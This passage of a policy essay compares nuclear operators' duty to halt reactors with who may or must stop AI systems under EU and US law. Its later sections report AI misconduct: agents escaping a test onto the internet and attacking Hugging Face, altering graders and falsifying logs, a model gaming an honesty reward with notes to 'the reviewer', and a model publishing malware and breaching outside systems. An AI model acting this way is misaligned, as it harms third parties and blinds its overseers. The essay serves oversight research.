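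The NRC wrote that the key question was whether a facility's safety relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is." A reactor that runs automatically all year is still in the dependent class if someone must open a valve in an accident. One that people adjust by hand every day can be self-reliant if it stays safe even when they make mistakes or are absent.

### The generally licensed reactor operator

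At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace both reactor operators and senior reactor operators. The regulation itself licenses anyone whose job may involve handling the controls and who follows its conditions, so operators don't apply to the NRC or receive individual license documents from it. Every holder may direct the others, so there is no senior rank.

The eCFR gives the terms for both kinds of operator under Part 53:

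| | Individually licensed | Generally licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the license | The NRC approves an application | A qualified person takes the job |
| Medical examination | Every two years | None required |
| First license examination | The NRC approves each one beforehand | The NRC approves the examination program |
| Repeat examinations | At least every two years | At an interval in the approved program |
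| Fixed term | Six years | None |

Operators under a general license must still undergo drug and alcohol testing and train on the plant or a simulator. The company sends the NRC their names once a year. The NRC can suspend any one of them for a willful violation or hazardous conduct, so they remain personally accountable. In its analysis of the proposed rules, the agency estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using them.

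A generally licensed operator's license explicitly requires them to comply with the plant's operating procedures, while the corresponding list of conditions for individually licensed operators doesn't mention those procedures. If a procedure calls for a trip at a certain reading, a generally licensed operator who ignores it breaks a condition of their own license.

The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority opposed the new class and wanted these operators to have licenses and medical checks like other operators. The NRC replied that they have little effect on safety because the plant doesn't rely on them for any safety function. That reply depends on the analysis behind the five tests being correct.

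### What people still do

A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to "continually monitor" any fueled reactor, and someone must be responsible for the plant at all times. The limits on who may handle the controls carry over from the older rules.

In both classes, the design must let licensed operators start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. The proposed rule required this only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might work offsite, and that a designer who had shown that the reactor could control its own power might not give them a shutdown control. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to every plant.

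Part 53 places the explicit duties to shut down a reactor on the company. If a plant no longer meets a minimum condition for its safety equipment, the company must shut it down or take a remedial action that the technical specifications allow. The company must also shut the plant down after an earthquake that exceeds the plant's operating limit or causes significant damage. An operator may have to carry out these shutdowns, but the regulation doesn't separately require the operator to do so. As at older plants, the operator's duty depends largely on the company's procedures.

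People also keep control over emergency departures from the license. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows these departures on much the same terms as section 50.54(x) does for older plants. A senior operator or, at a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator must approve the departure beforehand. That is a surprising amount of authority for a generally licensed operator, whom the safety analysis doesn't rely on, but it makes sense because an emergency that calls for breaking the license is probably one the analysts didn't foresee.

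The NRC also requires every plant to explain how operators can reach someone with engineering expertise when neither their procedures nor their training covers what is happening. This person can be offsite. NEI wanted to drop the requirement that they have a four-year degree, but the NRC kept it, accepting a professional engineer's license as an alternative. The NRC argued that people with a technical education are better able to work out the cause of a new kind of incident.

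Operators need good information to use any of these powers. The new rules require plants to show operators directly whether relief valves are open or closed, and to indicate automatically when a safety system has been bypassed. The crew at Three Mile Island had no direct indication of relief valve position.

### Refusing a demand for power

In one case, a machine may make a decision that would otherwise fall to an operator. Part 53 permits "load following", in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. An operator, an automated control system, or a protection system must be able to immediately refuse any demand that could threaten safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out. If a protection system does this, its setpoints must be more cautious than the ones the plant relies on for reactor protection.

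A company needs only one of the three, so no person has to approve or refuse each change. During load following, the rules also suspend the requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while other equipment that could affect reactor power is in use.

This transfer of authority is limited, because refusing a demand for more power leaves the reactor as it was, and the operator can still shut it down. A machine also suits the job because it can check every request against a fixed limit and isn't subject to schedule pressure. But it can refuse only what its designers built it to recognize, which is a reason to keep the operator's shutdown control separate.

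### Operating from a distance

Part 53 doesn't require operators to sit in a control room at the plant. The NRC lists remote operation among the features of the rules, and some designs have no traditional control room. In others, the operator might do other jobs around the site. The NRC noted that this operator might not hear an alarm at the panel, so it reviews how the whole job would work as well as the alarm display.

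One person may be licensed for several reactors in different places if the same company holds all the plant licenses. NEI wanted to let operators qualify for a reactor design in general, but the NRC rejected that because companies may run the same design with different procedures, training and technical specifications.

The staffing provisions set no fixed number of reactors per operator. Each company proposes a staffing plan for the NRC to approve. The number of reactors per operator matters most when several need attention at once, such as after an earthquake that requires all of them to shut down.

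A self-reliant plant could therefore run with no operator on site, but someone would still have to watch it remotely. A remote operator also depends on a communications link. Losing that link shouldn't endanger the core of a self-reliant plant, because the design has to cope without the operator anyway. But if a plant depends on human action, the link becomes part of the safety system, and a fault that damages both the reactor and the link would be especially dangerous.

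### Why a reactor might not need its operator

The physical argument is strongest for small reactors. A day after shutdown, decay heat is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percent of full thermal power, which is about 15 to 20 megawatts at a large 3,000-megawatt plant but less than 100 kilowatts in a 10-megawatt reactor.

Suppose that the small reactor contains 50,000 kilograms of hot graphite, and that each kilogram takes 1.5 kilojoules to warm by 1°C. If 100 kilowatts of decay heat went into the graphite and none escaped, it would warm by

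$$\frac{100}{50{,}000 \times 1.5} \approx 0.0013\ \text{°C per second}$$

or about 5°C an hour. In practice some heat would escape through the structure, and with good passive cooling (cooling that needs no pumps) the temperature would level off. The crew at Three Mile Island had minutes to understand their accident, while the operators of this reactor would have many hours, and might not need to do anything.

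This works only if the chain reaction has stopped. At full power the same graphite would warm 100 times faster, or about 8°C a minute. So a self-reliant design also has to stop the reaction without help, for instance by using fuel that becomes less reactive as it heats up.

NEI similarly argued that advanced reactors are simpler, have better displays and take longer to reach core damage. It added that no credible human error could affect safety in a design that passes the five tests. That would be a gain, since people have often made accidents worse while trying to help.

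The other main argument is about cost. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that staffing rules written for large reactors can become a main source of cost and complexity if regulators don't adjust them. It calls generally licensed operators a significant improvement for smaller or more autonomous plants.

### What the analysis might miss

The tests are weak because they cover only accidents that somebody has thought of. Duffey objected that risk assessments are limited and leave out some scenarios, and asked how the NRC would decide how much backup was enough. The agency replied that it would have to judge each application separately. That is reasonable for rules that cover many designs, but it doesn't answer the objection. The blocked scram pipes at Browns Ferry are a good reason to take the objection seriously, because the main risk study of the 1970s had treated that kind of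 failure as almost impossible.

New designs also have little operating history. The Breakthrough Institute welcomes the NRC's decision to accept other systematic studies in place of a full probabilistic risk assessment, because some technologies lack the data or operating record to support one. But a company can also use those studies to help show that its plant doesn't need an operator. A conclusion that people will never have to step in deserves less trust when there is little experience with the design.

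Demonstration reactors could help fill the gap. The NRC has issued a final rule that lets companies applying for a commercial license make more direct use of earlier Energy Department or War Department authorizations. But an authorization is a judgment that a reactor may run, which is much weaker evidence than years of running one.

Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted one person on every shift to have authority over all the work. He wrote that nuclear plants are exceptionally complex to manage, as the early accidents showed. The NRC called his proposal overly restrictive. In another comment, Keller complained that the proposed rules focused too heavily on reactor operators and ignored automation. The two positions are compatible, because a plant may still need someone in charge even if it doesn't need anyone to trip the reactor.

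### When can a human duty to halt be reduced?

Part 53 allows a plant to stop relying on its operators once the company has shown that the plant will reach a safe state both if nobody acts and if somebody does the wrong thing. Neither automation nor a long grace period is enough to meet this standard. The requirement about wrong actions would have mattered most at Three Mile Island.

The company must make this case to an independent regulator before the plant runs, and until it does, the plant counts as dependent on people. The company must also ensure the design still passes the tests after any changes, so a later modification that makes an operator's action necessary would undermine the basis for the lighter license.

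Even when no human action is needed according to the plant's safety analysis, the operator still has a manual control for shutting the reactor down. The NRC is right to keep this control, because the analysis may be wrong and a needless scram does less harm than failing to shut down when necessary.

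## Who has the power or the duty to stop an AI system today?

Under Part 53, operators at every reactor must be able to shut it down immediately, even if the safety analysis doesn't rely on them. The main American laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, regulate the companies that train the most capable models, but none requires a means of shutdown or names a person who must use one. An AI operator, meaning someone who watches a running AI system or training run and has the means to stop it, has only as much authority as their employer gives them.

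The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring that people be able to stop certain AI systems and that organizations suspend a system they have reason to think is risky. Those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The table covers stops for safety reasons. "None" means that the law has no rule on the point.

| Law and starting date | Who may stop the system | Who must stop it | On what trigger | Who can punish a failure |
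|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (December 2027 or August 2028) | The people assigned to oversee it | The organization using it | Reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk | National authorities, by fining the organization |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | None | None | None | The attorney general, if the developer breaks its own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | None | None | None | As in California |
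| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, with framework rules from 2028) | None | None | None | As in California |

### Europe's stop button

Articles 14 and 26 apply to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

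The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a system that its human overseers can interrupt "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and that then halts in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is sensible because cutting off an AI system that controls a machine could leave the machine in a dangerous position. The designer has to plan for what happens after the stop, as with decay heat in a reactor.

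The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its output. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue about how much control a particular system needs.

Article 14 gives overseers the power to stop a system but no duty to do so. It sets no condition under which they must use the stop button, and no penalty for a person who watches a system go wrong and does nothing.

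The article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. (Law enforcement and border agencies can be exempt.) The article doesn't require a second person to agree before somebody stops the system. Nuclear plants make a similar distinction between acting and stopping.

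### Europe's duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend use of an AI system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the product) without undue delay.

The duty applies once the deployer has reason to think there may be a risk, which is a low threshold. In that respect it resembles an American operator's duty to trip a reactor whose safety is in jeopardy, and it is just as hard to enforce because it sets no fixed limit.

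The article also sets no deadline for suspending the system, since "without undue delay" applies only to the duty to inform. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, but the sentence on incidents doesn't mention suspension. Such an incident would usually give the deployer reason to suspect a risk, so the general duty to suspend would probably still apply.

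The article sets one much clearer condition for stopping, which applies to police. An agency that uses AI to search recorded footage for a suspect must get authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority, in some cases up to 48 hours after starting. If the request is refused, the agency must stop that use immediately and delete the associated personal data. Nobody at the agency has to judge whether the system is dangerous, because the refusal alone requires the agency to stop.

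#### Who would press the button?

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer decides who is competent, and neither article requires a government examination or a personal license. The deployer also remains free to organize its own staff and resources.

The article also doesn't define what the overseer must have authority to do. AI Act Pilot, a compliance website, argues that a deployer doesn't meet the requirement if the person it names has no power to stop the system. This interpretation is reasonable because Article 14 expects the same person to be able to interrupt the system. But a deployer could give an overseer a working stop button and tell them to call a manager before pressing it. Neither article expressly forbids this, and no regulator has yet had to decide whether such an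 overseer has enough authority.

An organization could therefore have a duty to suspend a system that its overseer has the power, but no duty, to stop. Suppose a bank's overseer sees signs that a credit-scoring system is treating applicants unlawfully and reports them to a manager, who does nothing. The bank may have broken its duty to suspend the system. The overseer could have pressed the stop button, but these articles didn't require it.

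AI Act Pilot puts the maximum fine for a deployer at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, which would give investigators some evidence. These logs are harder to leave blank than the control room log at Watts Bar, but they won't record what the overseer was thinking.

#### A later start, and no cover for training

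The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that entered into force on July 27. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the stand-alone uses listed in the act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for the systems under Annex I. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

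Even then, the two articles will do little for a person watching a training run. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use", and Article 26 regulates those who use them. The act covers general-purpose models, the kind that the leading AI companies train, in a separate chapter. The person overseeing a diagnostic system at a hospital would have a stop button, but Articles 14 and 26 would not give an engineer at the company training the underlying model a right to stop the training.

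### What the three states require

The American state laws instead cover developers of "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's law came first. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, responses to safety incidents and the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Stopping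 a model isn't one of the ten, although a developer could include it under several of them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law, but it does require each large developer to name individuals as first, second and third points of contact for the state. These contacts receive government inquiries, and the act gives them no authority over the model.

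Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest to requiring a check on who has power inside a company. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, whose report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could report that the executive in charge of safety can't halt a training run, and the company would have to publish the report with appropriate redactions. But the act doesn't require the executive to have that power, so the finding wouldn't by itself put the company in breach.

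From January 2027, New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment. The two acts contain no other express ban on running a model, and this one depends on paperwork and fees, regardless of how the model behaves.

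#### Incidents trigger a report

All three laws define a "critical safety incident", and they use almost the same four descriptions:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
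- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

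These are deadlines for informing the government. A developer that found its model deceiving it could report this on time, leave the model running and still comply with the incident rules. That might break other laws or the developer's own framework, but the incident itself doesn't create a duty to stop the model.

The definition would also be a poor trigger for such a duty if a legislature wanted to add one. Three of the four descriptions require harm to have happened already, whereas a setpoint trips a reactor before anything breaks. Only the fourth description, deception, could give an AI operator a comparable warning, and someone would have to judge whether the behavior shows a materially greater risk.

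### How California dropped the shutdown requirement

California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that did require a means of shutdown. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a July hearing, developers would have had to prepare safety protocols before training, build in the capability to shut a model down, and assess it before release. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers.

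Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. A working group he then convened recommended a policy framework in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law.

The committee proposed a much weaker shutdown provision for SB 53. The provision would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but the committee stressed that it wouldn't require them to keep that ability. The law that California enacted in September 2025 omits even the disclosure requirement.

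The disclosure would have taken developers very little work, since a company presumably knows whether it can turn off its own model. It would also have given the public important information, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model after releasing its weights for anyone to download. The "under their control" condition would have excluded those copies, but a company's answer would still have shown whether it had planned for an emergency in the systems it ran itself.

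### When a developer writes its own duty

The state laws can still make a halt rule binding if a developer chooses to adopt one. Each law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if they don't. A developer that wrote "we will suspend training if a model passes this threshold" would therefore risk a fine if it kept training a model that had passed it. TVA's written "stop when unsure" instruction bound that company in much the same way.

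A developer can also remove the rule later. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. None of the three acts requires a regulator to approve the change first, or specifies which version binds the developer before publication. A company that reached its own threshold during an expensive training run would have a strong reason to reconsider the threshold. Managers at Watts Bar changed one word of a procedure to keep a startup on schedule, even though the regulator had an inspector on site.

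The penalties may also encourage vague promises, because it is easier for the attorney general to prove that a company broke a precise limit than that it failed to take "appropriate measures". Since the laws set no minimum rule for halting, a cautious company lawyer might recommend the vaguer wording. The frameworks are public, though, so customers, employees and journalists can compare them, which puts some pressure on companies to be precise.

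The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that these rules cover, takes in about $1.4 million a day:

$$\frac{\$500 \text{ million}}{365} \approx \$1.37 \text{ million}$$

A $1 million fine is therefore less than 18 hours of its revenue. If keeping a promise to halt meant shutting down all its services for a day, breaking the promise could be cheaper. For larger companies, the fine is an even smaller share of revenue. This comparison leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility that a court would count several violations. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, as in Europe, equals about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size.

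All of these penalties apply to the company. None of the three acts creates a license that an individual AI operator could lose, or a personal fine for failing to stop a model.

### Employees may report a danger

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, a developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report each month on what the company has done.

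The protection covers disclosing information. Suppose an employee halts a training run without permission, reports the danger and is fired. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company would probably cite the unauthorized halt. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that, but the employee would have been safer legally if they had reported the danger and let the run continue.

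Illinois has similar protections for reporting but lacks California's special rule on what the company must prove. New York's act has no whistleblower section, though employees there may have rights under other laws.

A Californian employee may safely report to, among others, a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue", but the law doesn't require a developer to appoint such a person.

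### Amodei's proposal for a government block

Congress has not filled these gaps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and limits on the pace of the whole industry.

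The second principle would let the government stop an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the essay as calling for this power to cover "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

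This would fill the "who may stop" column for training runs, which none of the laws in the table does. But the power would differ from a reactor operator's. An administrative process suits decisions about whether a company may start training or release a model, like the NRC's decisions about whether a company may run a plant. It is too slow for a model that begins attacking other computers in the middle of the night. Someone at the company would have to stop that model, and the passage Stanton quotes gives no individual employee the right or duty to do so.

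The embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they might notice that a company was ignoring a danger, but they would need someone else to act on it.

Amodei's speed limit is closer to an automatic rule. A company would have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The delay would apply even if the company had found nothing wrong with the model, so employees wouldn't have to argue for one each time. They might still argue about whether a model was capable enough for the rule to apply.

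#### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei calls the period experimental.

The company also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Six weeks matters in a field where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

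The delay is good evidence that a company can hold back a training run when its leaders want to, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an AI operator wanted to stop and the leaders didn't. The delay also came before training started, so the company didn't have to abandon a half-finished run.

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". In the table's terms, the company is free to stop, only its own word obliges it to, and the trigger is its own belief. No outside body could punish it simply for carrying on, unless it had put the promise in its framework. California does prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

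#### Critics and prospects

After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his November essay, Amodei partly conceded the point, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

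According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the new proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might be willing to work with the Democrats.

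A federal law could also weaken the state rules. Amodei wants one that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead overrode the states, developers in California could lose even the duty to follow their own frameworks, because the state's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

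## Could AI operators carry a licensed duty to halt?

A duty like the reactor operator's could work now for people who supervise AI security tests and training runs. It would be harder to apply to a hosted model, which a company runs on its own computers for customers who may depend on it. It would be harder still to apply to a fleet of agents, in which many AI programs use software tools to carry out tasks at the same time. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the duty could cover little more than the decision to publish them.

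The reactor arrangement depends on seven conditions, which AI systems meet unevenly.

| Condition | Reactor | Training run | Hosted model | Fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable operator with a working control | Yes, by law | Possible now | Possible, but the control must be able to stop part of the service | Often split between companies |
| Measured values with agreed limits | Yes | A few | A few | Mainly limits on access |
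| A known safer state after stopping | Yes, with cooling | Yes, a saved copy | Depends on who relies on it | Only if every agent stops |
| Enough time to act | Seconds to hours | Usually hours or days | Varies | Sometimes minutes or less |
| An independent automatic layer | Yes | Recent and partial | Yes, for some kinds of misuse | Recent and partial |
| A bearable cost of needless halts | Yes, about a day's output | Yes, if short | Yes, if short or partial | Low for one agent |
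| A licensing body outside the employer | Yes, the NRC | No | No | No |

### Who holds the control?

Federal rules require a licensed person to stay within reach of a reactor's controls. A training run could have an equivalent operator, because one company usually controls all the computers and an engineer can stop the run. Shutting down an AI system is technically relatively simple as long as it is confined to data centers, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

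Operators of a hosted model need to be able to shut off part of the service as well as all of it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the U.S. government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until July 1. An operator who can cut off one customer, one region or one software tool can justify halting sooner, because a mistaken halt does less harm.

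When AI agents cause trouble, the person who sees it may not be able to stop it at the source. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

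*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties every agent to a responsible person. Each agent would have a named owner, who writes down its purpose in one line. The agent would get only the access it needs for that purpose, and it would shut down on a set expiry date unless someone extended it. An agent that everyone forgot about would stop, as a reactor channel trips when it loses power.

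Perez also points out that an AI system, unlike a reactor, may act against being stopped.

### What would the operator measure?

Engineers set a reactor's limits from the temperatures and pressures that damage fuel and pipes, but nobody has a comparable number for how dangerous an AI model is.

For some jobs, an AI operator can rely on yes-or-no readings, such as whether a test network has connected to an outside address or an agent has used a password that nobody issued to it. Either event shows that the system has left the conditions its company approved, which is enough to require a halt. The 5% power limit at Hanbit 1 worked the same way. It was the most power the test allowed, far below the reactor's normal operating power.

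The warning signs in training are vaguer. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is hard to imagine anyone setting a limit for such behavior in advance. A duty to halt training runs would therefore need a clause for the operator's own judgment, like the reactor operator's duty to act when safety is in jeopardy, and that clause would be just as hard to enforce.

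### What happens after the stop?

A scrammed reactor still needs cooling, but the crew knows what to do next. A halted training run is simpler because it leaves a saved copy on disk. Anthropic has also stopped parts of its training for longer periods. It froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model learns) for about a month in April 2026, and that summer it paused the higher-risk ones for several weeks. Anthropic lost time to these pauses but reports no harm to the models.

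Suddenly withdrawing a hosted model could hurt people if, for example, a hospital used it to sort urgent cases. Perez compares this kind of problem to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in sequence. An AI company could plan a similar sequence, in which the operator might first remove the model's access to tools, then refuse new tasks, then move critical customers to an older model or a manual procedure. Where sudden loss of the model would endanger someone, the operator's duty should be to start that sequence at once. The company would have to prepare the fallbacks beforehand, and Perez argues that some of them shouldn't depend on AI at all.

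Stopping agents can leave files partly moved and payments incomplete. It also doesn't undo what they have already done on other people's computers. That harm still needs attention after the halt, as decay heat does after a scram.

No operator can recall downloaded weights. Each organization that runs a copy could employ someone to halt it, but the other copies would keep running. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, once the weights are public there is no company in which to place a supervisor. The last useful halt comes before publication, so a license could give its holder the power to block a release until the agreed tests are complete.

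### Who acts first, the machine or the person?

In a reactor, the automatic trip handles fast problems and the operators back it up. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement after the incidents described below. It built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

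Someone watching a training run usually has hours or days to halt it, because the model's behavior changes gradually. An agent with internet access can do damage in minutes, so a person can only be the second line of defense.

The automatic monitor and the operator provide more protection if one fault can't disable both. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during OpenAI's tests, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. If the monitor and the operator had both relied on those logs, the agents would have misled both. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a separate system, never the agent itself, write the logs.

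### What does a needless halt cost?

The threshold rule for scrams works for AI services too. Let $R$ be the service's hourly revenue, $h$ the length of the halt in hours, $D$ the harm that the outage does to customers, and $L$ the cost of the accident that a halt would prevent. Halting is the cheaper choice, on average, when the probability $p$ of that accident satisfies

$$p > \frac{Rh + D}{L}$$

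Suppose a service earns $10 billion a year, or about $1.14 million an hour, and the accident would cost $1 billion, the damage figure the state laws use to define a catastrophic risk.

| Halt | Cost if needless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, for 1% of customers | $11,400 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 hour, for everyone | $1.14 million | 1 in 880 |
| 1 hour, if customers also lose ten times the revenue | $12.6 million | 1 in 80 |
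| 1 day, for everyone | $27.4 million | 1 in 36 |

Halting this large service for an hour costs about as much as halting a reactor for a day, and the threshold is similar. For a service earning $500 million a year, an hour costs about $57,000 and the threshold is 1 in 17,500. The third row matters most for policy, because harm to customers can easily outweigh the company's own loss. A regulator should account for that harm even if the company ignores it when setting its triggers.

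Halting a training run loses no revenue, but it leaves computers idle and lets competitors gain ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the lost ground as something no single company can accept alone. Losing ground is a serious problem in a long pause but a minor one in a halt of a few hours. A duty that applied to every large developer would reduce the problem further, because competitors would have to stop under the same conditions.

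### Who would issue the license?

None of the AI laws described earlier creates a counterpart to the NRC's operator license.

Sharma (2025) makes a detailed case for licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, so that they could refuse orders to build faster when rushing would risk malpractice. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) had outlined how licensing would work. Federal or state law would require the license, and a body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements and write the rules. This would cover far more people than a duty to halt requires, because it would license everyone who builds the systems, not just those who watch them run.

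Sharma's license would protect its holder better than a reactor operator's does in one respect, because an AI engineer could keep it when moving to a rival company or a new venture. A reactor operator's license ends with the job.

In July 2026, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A separate bill would require independent security audits by auditors whom the Department of Commerce accredits. An office that can accredit auditors could probably learn to examine operators too, but Reuters doesn't describe either bill as creating a license for operators.

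### A test case: Claude in other people's computers

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each of the seven test runs involved, a model had to break into a target machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

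The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. It found the other three in July, when it checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything either, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

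#### What could a person on shift have seen?

The clearest case involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881. By action 69 it had settled on uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It then spent hundreds of actions trying to register an email address, find a phone number and get money to pay for one. It published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

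An operator could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the plan. The first outside connection contradicted the basic description of the test. Anthropic thinks the search for money and a phone number was odd enough that a human participant would probably have realized the exercise had become real.

In two other incidents, the first sign was that the test had stopped working. An internal research model lost its target when the target machine reached a 24-hour limit and shut itself off. While searching for it, the model broke into neighboring systems that belonged to other organizations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times before the run ended, and between attempts it entered a third party's machine. An operator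 who saw either problem could have stopped the test with almost no loss, because there was nothing left to measure.

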